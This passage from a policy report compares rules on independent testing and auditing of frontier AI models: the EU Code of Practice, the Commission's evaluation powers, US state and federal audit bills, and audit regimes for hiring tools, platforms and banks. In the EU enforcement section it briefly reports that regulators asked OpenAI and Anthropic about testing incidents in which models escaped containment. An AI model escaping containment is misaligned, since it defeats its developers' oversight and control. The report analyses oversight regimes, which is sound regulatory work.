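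Developers must attach any available reports from the evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. A confidentiality agreement could therefore keep an evaluator's report out of the file. The developer would still have to include all evaluation results that help in understanding the risks, but the AI Office would be reading the developer's account of them rather than the evaluator's.

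A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it first provides an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. It can leave the evaluators' reports out of the interim version, so the AI Office might receive them three weeks after the public starts using the model.

Companies publish only a summary of the report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards if disclosed. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code does not expressly require it to name the outside evaluators or reproduce their conclusions. Companies need not publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

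### How the clause changed, and the objections to it

The first draft appeared in late 2024, and the European Commission took written comments on it until 28 November. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes a clause under which signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The clause listed the AI Office as one possible tester, alongside "appropriate third-party evaluators". According to The Decoder's summary, the developer's safety report would contain "internal or external test results".

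The third draft, from March 2025, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final chapter has ten. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters left out key performance indicators (numerical measures of compliance), strengthened the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect them in the final version. The final version's clause on outside testing likewise sets no score or quota, but requires developers to report who tested the model and under what conditions.

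The final text replaces "sufficient" testing with rules on qualification, access and time, and adds a definition of independence. The AI Office is no longer a suggested tester. Evaluators' reports now go to the AI Office together with the developer's own results, and a developer with no outside evaluation has to justify the gap. The two exemptions narrow the cases in which outside testing is necessary. In *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, assessed eight developers, three of them Chinese, against the two appendices.

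Some in the industry opposed the whole Code. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, complaining that it went far beyond the Act. The complaint has some basis on outside testing. Under Recital 114 internal testing can be enough, while the Code normally requires external testing as well. Supporters can reply that signing is voluntary, and that Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, which a company's own staff may not be able to provide alone.

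Developers also object to long testing periods and to unrestricted access for outsiders, because a month of testing can delay a release and deeper access brings a risk of leaks. Samwald and colleagues wrote in the Code's preamble that assessing systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources". But they conceded that the 20 days are an example, that effort should be proportionate to the risk, and that developers need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A developer could therefore reduce the delay by bringing evaluators in while the model is still in development.

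The Code tells developers to weigh the security risk of deeper access and take suitable precautions, which may include background checks. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue for going further and treat security as a problem to solve in designing the evaluation. This answers the worry about leaks well but does not address cost or delay. The flexible wording of the Code's final text also lets each developer largely decide for itself how much access to give.

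### The Commission's power to test models itself

The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint outside experts to do so, rather than rely on evaluators that developers choose. *Article 92*, also in its online edition of the Act, lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may do so to check compliance if the information it has requested from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that these enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

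The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted in July 2026. Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the systems that run it. The Commission may also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to learn which attacks they are trying and prepare for them.

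Experts can come from an open call, a standing list, the scientific panel or public procurement. When the Commission judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider under evaluation or with any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout. A provider can raise concerns about an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

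The 12-month look-back does not automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban would have excluded many of the people who know frontier models best, since contracts with developers are one of the main ways to gain that experience. The Commission will have to decide how recent a contract is too recent, and the AI Office's scoring system will not settle this. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop did not cover experts appointed under Article 92.

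The EU therefore has three kinds of outside evaluation, with different answers to the six questions:

| Question | Before release, under the Code | After release, under the Code | By the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developer | Developer, by published criteria | Commission |
| Payment and ties | No financial dependence; fees not addressed | No financial dependence; free access to the model | Commission weighs ties to any provider |
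| Access | "Adequate", up to internals | Released version and one with the fewest safeguards | Up to employee level |
| Time | 20 business days as an example | Not stated | Commission sets deadlines for granting access |
| Scope | Systemic risks; division of work not stated | Not stated, within safety and legal limits | Compliance or systemic risk |
| Publication | Evaluator keeps control, subject to confidentiality | Normally at most 30 business days' delay | Experts must protect confidential information |

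### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found supervision very cooperative until then.

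More pointed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed in October, about the testing incidents that had preceded the White House Accord. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a Dublin conference the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Members of the scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had escaped containment, and how they had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices.

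*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So the Commission has not yet moved on to an Article 92 evaluation of OpenAI or Anthropic. The requests may still lead to one, but the Act allows an evaluation for compliance purposes only when the information already gathered is insufficient.

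The main legal dispute is whether the Act, which exempts research, covers incidents that happened during internal testing. Lawyers question whether it does, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly. Article 55 gives that view some support, since it requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its release or use. If the narrower reading prevails, a developer could keep a dangerous model in-house for months before the Act required any internal or external testing.

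Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. The AI Office is exploring a related idea, embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's systems for an extended period but are not on its staff. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027. Its questions include how long embedded evaluators should stay, who settles disputes over the scope of their work, on what grounds a provider may redact or delay their reports, and whether those reports should indicate what the provider removed.

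## American state laws and federal bills on independent auditors

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so the binding American rules for frontier developers come from the states. California legislated first, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires them to hire an outside auditor.

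California and Connecticut instead plan to approve expert assessors, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but do not require any developer to use one. Bills in Congress would combine the two approaches.

### Who can be an auditor in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later, these companies must hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and model reports.

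The Act's requirements for auditors are more limited than Kalkar and colleagues' summary, which says auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developer. The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that had hired a few such specialists for earlier projects could probably qualify. The firm need not have tested a model itself, and no state body checks its qualifications in advance.

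The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. The Act does not define that term, but owning the other's shares is the clearest case. The developer may pay for the audit as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The Act does not limit how much of the auditor's income can come from the developer. A firm that earned 80 percent of its income from one developer might qualify in Illinois, though it would probably fail the EU Code's test of financial dependence.

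The Act also does not expressly ban an auditor from selling the developer other services or from auditing controls it helped design. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may rule out some of this, and must list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, as in most of the third-party schemes that Raji and colleagues examined in other industries.

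Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the Act describes "a profession that does not exist". They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Act. The companies have until 2028 to find auditors, but unlike the EU's Code, the Act has no exemption for a developer that looks for an auditor and cannot find one.

### What the auditor sees and what the public sees

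The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, forbid note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality. "Materials" clearly covers documents, but less clearly covers interviews with staff or use of the model. The Act sets no minimum length for an audit and no deadline for finishing one.

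The auditor's report must describe:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", with any material deviations and the reasons for them
- the developer's internal controls, in detail
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the people who carried out the audit and their conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The Act gives the auditor no right to publish independently.

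State officials receive the redacted copy too. In this respect, Illinois gives its officials less than the EU gives the AI Office, which receives developers' own Model Reports with redactions only for national security. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests when the state holds them, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but the audit clause gives officials no right to demand them.

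A developer that fails to get a required audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect these penalties.

### No clause requires an attack on the model

The Illinois Act does not require the auditor, or anyone else, to red-team a model, though two of its clauses come close. The developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether the safeguards against those risks work. Its report on each new model must summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. Under these clauses, a developer could write that it uses third parties whenever its staff think it useful, and then report that none took part.

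The framework still matters, because the developer must comply with it. Suppose Cedar, the imaginary developer from the EU examples, promises in its framework to give outside red-teamers four weeks with every major model. If the red-teamers got only one week, the auditor should report a deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. If they got four weeks and found a universal jailbreak, and Cedar then followed its own procedure for accepting the risk, the auditor could truthfully report substantial compliance. If Cedar had promised no red-teaming, the auditor would have no red-teaming commitment to check.

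The law makes a developer's promises enforceable but lets the developer decide how much to promise, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. An auditor might argue for adversarial testing because the Act requires audits to follow "best practices" and Brundage and colleagues recommend such testing. The developer could answer that the audit concerns compliance, and that attacking the model isn't reasonably necessary to establish it.

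### California and New York

The Illinois clauses on third parties are modeled on California's frontier law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). The California law requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Neither California's law nor New York's RAISE Act requires outside audits. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the audit requirement is what separates Illinois from both states.

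In September 2026 California's governor signed two more laws, which deal with the assessors instead of the developers. One is SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write rules for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028, including grounds for suspending them. In writing the rules, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

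The law's description of independence closely resembles the EU Code's definition, except on money. The Code rules out financial dependence, whereas California asks only that financial relationships should not affect the IVO's judgement. California's test is weaker because a firm's income is much easier to measure than the effect of that income on its judgement.

SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire an IVO. It also gives IVOs no right of access to models, so a developer that hires one will negotiate access with it. Designation brings a company little legal protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

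A California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis describes an earlier version of the law that included a dedicated state commission and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted text has neither. It instead requires the agency to convene working groups on standards, whose members must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The developers' staff will therefore help shape the criteria for the people who assess their employers.

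The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that checked whether a developer had followed its SB 53 framework would probably have to register, but one hired only to look for jailbreaks might not, unless the developer relied on its tests to comply with the law.

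AB 1405 has the most detailed independence rules of the state laws:

- Auditors may not evaluate a system or control that they materially designed, built or operated for the company.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.
- A firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit.
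- A firm may not audit a company if it has any interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count by itself.

The ban on auditing one's own work covers the case Avani Desai worried about in the White House Accord. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the company within days of finishing the report.

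Each audit report must list any matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in access or evidence. This would make a thin audit much easier to recognise, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the law's independence rules, and also its reporting rules if they cover the required subjects.

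### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut offers companies a legal benefit for using an independent verification organisation (IVO). Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), or HB 5222, requires the Department of Consumer Protection to run a pilot programme from October 2027 until the end of March 2031. The department may approve up to five IVOs, and companies may volunteer their AI models for verification.

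An applicant must name the harms it intends to prevent and, for each risk, propose an acceptable level, a way to measure it and a target. In a press release from Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, Johns Hopkins University professor Gillian Hadfield instead describes a model in which the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts verify whether companies meet them. Under the Connecticut pilot, the experts also propose the outcomes, and the department decides whether to approve their organisation. This uses the experts' knowledge, but an applicant that wants customers has a reason to propose targets that companies can easily meet.

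Suppose that Cedar's model is verified for the risk of giving dangerous medical advice, and a user sues after following its advice and falling ill. Cedar may show the court its verification as evidence, unless the injury came from a risk outside the verification's approved scope. If the state sues Cedar instead, Cedar may not use the verification as evidence, and the verification creates no presumption in its favour. Cedar also loses the legal benefit of verification if it acted recklessly, materially misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required.

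This reward is modest because the court does not have to accept that a verified company took reasonable care, and it might have admitted such evidence under ordinary rules anyway. But these limits make companies less likely to buy verification mainly for legal protection. The state can also withdraw an IVO's approval if a material flaw in the IVO's methods led to a verified model causing the type of harm that the programme was meant to prevent.

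### The federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive federal AI framework proposed in Congress. It would require frontier developers to undergo audits twice a year, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Department of Commerce, would license the IVOs that conduct the audits. The draft would also suspend some state AI laws for three years and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

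On 23 July the two representatives turned the frontier part of the draft into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It sorts developers into two tiers by their finances over the previous 36 months. Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, would need a yearly compliance audit. This requirement would cover a start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI development and earned $100 million, whose revenue would be too low to meet the Illinois threshold.

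The audit clause matches Illinois's almost word for word, including the ban on financial interests and the publication of a redacted report. One difference is that auditors would get timely access to "records, personnel, systems" as well as materials. This should allow them to interview staff, and it gives them a stronger argument that they should be allowed to use the model.

Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain an IVO for continuous assessment, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would set its own reporting schedule but report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit findings before officials saw them. The report would have to describe any material limit on the IVO's access.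 The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that an IVO would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict the model.

Unlike the compliance auditor, the IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. The standard, that a model's anticipated benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, leaves a lot of room for judgement. Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits but could cause a $100 billion disaster. An IVO that put the chance of disaster at 1 percent would calculate an expected harm of $1 billion and pass the model, while one that put it at 15 percent would calculate $15 billion and fail it.

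The bill's definition of an assessment does not mention red-teaming. Licence applicants would propose their own methods, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, which could include adversarial tests. An IVO could also subcontract part of the work, so a licensed accounting firm could bring in red-teaming specialists.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. The catastrophe would have to be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. They do not report who would license the assessors or how often assessments would occur. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar threshold for emergency orders against a model, but its regular reports and corrective actions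 would apply well before a risk became imminent.

The other measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Who approves assessors | Must developers use one? | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody in advance | Yes, if large | Yearly |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | No schedule |
| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | No | Each IVO sets its own procedures, with reassessment after material changes |
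| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI | Yes | Twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Nobody in advance | Yes, if large | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Yes, if very large | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to its sponsors' summary. Illinois's Act requires the state to recognise federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent, including on independent audits, and a developer could then comply with those instead. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act still in House committees, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

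### Licensing and false assurance

The argument for licensing is that someone other than the developer should decide who is qualified to check it. In Illinois, a developer can hire any firm that arguably meets the Act's conditions, and the state would find out about a poor choice only after the audit. A licensing body can examine an applicant's methods and finances beforehand and revoke the licence later. Licensing also sets a common minimum, which Desai found missing from the Accord.

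The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. An IVO that stayed silent to please a client would therefore risk losing its licence. The bill would also require IVOs to show independence from the AI industry as a whole, which is a much broader test than having no financial interest in one client.

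A licence does not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of the licensed firms, as car owners tend to do with vehicle inspectors. IVOs may also struggle to be independent of the industry as a whole if developers pay their fees, and Kalkar and colleagues propose a shared fund to separate IVOs from developers. They add that qualified evaluators are scarce and often share professional networks and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. A licensing body might therefore find few suitable applicants unless it accepts firms that think like the companies they assess.

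Audits can also make people more confident than the evidence justifies. If an auditor reports that a developer "substantially complied" with its own framework, a customer may conclude that the model is safe, even if the framework was weak and nobody attacked the model. If an IVO sees only what the developer chooses to show, it is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", according to a description that Kalkar and colleagues quote. They warn that such a system can look independent while working largely on the developers' terms.

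The problem is worse when a developer releases a new model between audits. If an Illinois audit ended in January and the new model came out in March, customers might wait until the following year for an audit that covered it, and might rely on the January report in the meantime. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the IVO assessed, and that a new version needs a new review.

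Several of the laws include some protection against false assurance. Both California laws state that designation or registration is not an endorsement by the state, and AB 1405 makes auditors list what they did not check. Connecticut limits a verification to the risks it covered. In Illinois, the published report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so a careful reader could tell if an audit consisted only of interviews and documents, unless the developer redacted that part. The immunity in the Great American draft would have the opposite effect, because customers who relied on a careless IVO's report could not sue the IVO for negligence.

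## Older laws that define an independent tester

Illinois's audit law and the FRONTIER Act define an auditor's independence mainly by forbidding financial interests. Three laws from 2021 and 2022, all older than the first White House pledge, set more detailed conditions. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms, and is the only one of these laws that requires testers to carry out attacks. Researchers have studied audits under the first two, but Illinois will have none until 2028.

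### New York City's hiring law

Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool, such as software that scores CVs, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined the auditor in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. An auditor does not qualify if it:

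- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with the tool's vendor or an employer that uses it
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them during the audit

The first condition has no time limit, so it is stricter than a 12-month look-back. The other two apply only during the audit, so someone could leave the vendor's payroll in March and audit the tool in April, provided they had never worked on it. The rule does not mention the auditor's fee, which presumably doesn't count as a financial interest, since otherwise no paid auditor could qualify. It also lets the employer choose the auditor. Raji and colleagues had criticised the city council's earlier proposal for not making clear how auditors would be selected or vetted.

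The auditor follows a fixed formula, dividing the rate at which the tool selects each group by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using a tool whatever its ratio.

The rule also does not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Most employers lease these tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's underlying software or training data.

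### What happened when employers chose and paid the auditors

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the first systematic check, made in late 2023, a few months after enforcement began. For the study, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the research team found that 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notices the law requires for applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

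These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the tool's output largely determines the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, because it came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates.

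Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8. In a companion study, however, people who worked for audit firms said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several firms also reported that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. These employers had a reason not to post them, because a poor ratio could be used against them in a discrimination lawsuit and the city's fines were small by comparison. Even a fully independent auditor may have no influence over whether anyone reads the report.

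*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every audit the researchers could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, from 44 reports. They identified only 11 auditors, and the three busiest had produced more than half of the reports. The quality varied a lot. The rule allows auditors to use invented "test data" when there is too little real data, and some had used a random number generator to make up applicants' scores. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool in any respect.

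Missing data could also change the results. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group and half of the most selected group, a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their group. If all 50 belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them, that group's selection rate would fall to 30 percent (45 of 150) and the ratio to 0.6. Using this worst case, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the true ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

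Neither study shows that the auditors did weak work because their clients paid them. The rule itself allowed much of the weak work, including using test data and leaving out small groups. But the auditors had little reason to do more than the rule required, and the city was not checking.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

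### The Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines, those used each month by at least about a tenth of the EU's population, to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The auditor checks whether they meet the Act's duties, such as assessing the risks a platform poses to society and explaining how it recommends content. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). An Article 37 audit of ChatGPT would cover these duties, which don't include red-teaming the model.

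Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces in full, sets three specific limits on the auditor's business with the platform:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit to selling none in the 12 months after it.
- It may not audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years.
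- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out how the audits should work, defines the first limit broadly. Other services include even one-off tests of content moderation that a platform ordered for internal purposes, but not ordinary financial audits. The platform chooses the auditor and checks its independence, but must not influence its methods, tests or conclusions. It must give the auditor access to its data, premises and test environments, and make staff available to explain them.

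The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends remedies unless the opinion is "positive". The platform then has a month to adopt a plan to carry out the recommendations or explain why it won't. It must also publish the audit report, minus confidential information. On paper, these rules are much stronger than New York's.

### The first rounds of DSA audits

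Nineteen companies published their first audits under the Digital Services Act at the end of 2024. The large accounting and consulting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). On average, the auditors judged that companies had complied with more than 85 percent of the requirements (Tech Policy Press, *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments*).

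Holznagel (2025) explains in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* why such scores may mean little. Under its contract with Meta for the Facebook audit, EY would not offer legal interpretations, so it used Meta's definitions as its criteria. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way, which Meta defined as within 72 hours. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated in their reports that they gave no opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. Auditors seem to have done little hands-on testing, such as creating dummy accounts or trying to get around a platform's protections.

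EY also gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the Commission was investigating Meta. The firms argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for withholding a conclusion and thinks the obligations under investigation are the ones that most need an audit. Albert suspects the firms were also worried about legal liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

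By contrast, FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave opinions on matters under investigation and was the only auditor to give negative opinions on risk management. It found, for instance, that X could not produce a risk assessment that the company said existed. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on risk management, citing the investigation and legal uncertainty. For the second round, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. Of the 19 companies, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

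Changing auditors is legal, and X may have had other reasons. Holznagel also allows that X may have been less compliant than other platforms. But the case shows that the law's limits on ties, which keep an auditor from staying too long, don't protect an auditor that a platform wants to replace. Every other auditor could see that X had replaced the most critical firm.

The audits were still useful. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), which studied all nineteen first-round reports, found that they documented significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out their transparency duties. Because the reports were published, outsiders could also find weaknesses in the audits themselves, including the terms of EY's contract. Reports from the third year are now coming out, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public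 library where people can search them alongside the earlier ones.

### How banks hire people to attack them

DORA is the closest legal counterpart to red-teaming by a determined attacker. Article 26 requires financial firms that their supervisors select, including the largest banks, to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years unless the supervisor changes the interval. Testers imitate the criminals or state hackers most likely to target that particular firm, and they attack the live systems that it uses for its business. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190, the technical standard for these tests, fills in the procedure:

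1. The bank works out which critical functions, such as payments, the test should cover. The supervisor must approve the scope.
2. A threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the bank and how. The bank's control team, a small group that manages the test, selects at least three attack scenarios.
3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks. The bank's security staff are not told, so they respond as they would to a real intrusion. If the testers get stuck, the control team can help them past the obstacle so that they can test what lies behind it.
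4. Testers and defenders go over the attack together afterwards. The bank plans its repairs and sends the supervisor a summary of the findings, and the supervisor attests that the test met the rules.

The third step is sensible because all hired testers have limited time. A real attacker might spend a year getting through the first barrier. The bank can let testers with 12 weeks through it and still learn whether the next barrier works.

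Under Article 27, testers must show expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red-teaming. They must be certified by an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct, and they must carry insurance against their own misconduct and negligence. They must also provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of the test. Under the technical standard, outside testers need at least five references from earlier work. Their team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two more members with two years each.

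A bank may use its own staff as testers if the supervisor approves, verifies that the bank has enough dedicated resources and ensures that conflicts of interest are avoided. The threat intelligence must still come from outside the bank, and every third test must use external testers. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only external testers.

| Question | Local Law 144 | DSA Article 37 | DORA |
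|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Employer | Platform | Bank, among testers who meet the standard |
| Payment and ties | No past role in the tool; no job or financial interest during the audit | Platform pays; limits on related services, length of engagement and fees | Bank pays for external testers; conflicts of interest restricted |
| Access | Not stated | Data, premises, staff and test environments | Live systems, which testers attack |
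| Time | Not stated | Not stated | At least 12 weeks of attack |
| Scope | Fixed calculation | All the platform's duties under the Act | Bank proposes, supervisor approves |
| Publication | Employer posts a summary | Platform publishes the report | Findings go to the supervisor |

### Which rules would carry over to AI models

Supervisor approval of the scope would be the easiest requirement to apply to AI red-teaming. A developer that wanted to limit testers to 300 requests of its own choosing would first have to justify that limit to an official. The official would need enough technical knowledge to see why the limit mattered, which would be difficult for a state attorney general's office but less so for the EU's AI Office.

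The DSA's ban on related services is harder to copy because there are few qualified testers. Suppose that six firms can competently attack a frontier model, and the imaginary developer Cedar has hired four of them for private tests in the past year. A rule like the DSA's would bar all four from auditing Cedar's safeguards. A firm that audited Cedar every year could never do private testing for it. Large accounting firms can accept this because they have many other clients, but a specialist firm with ten staff might choose the private work over the audits.

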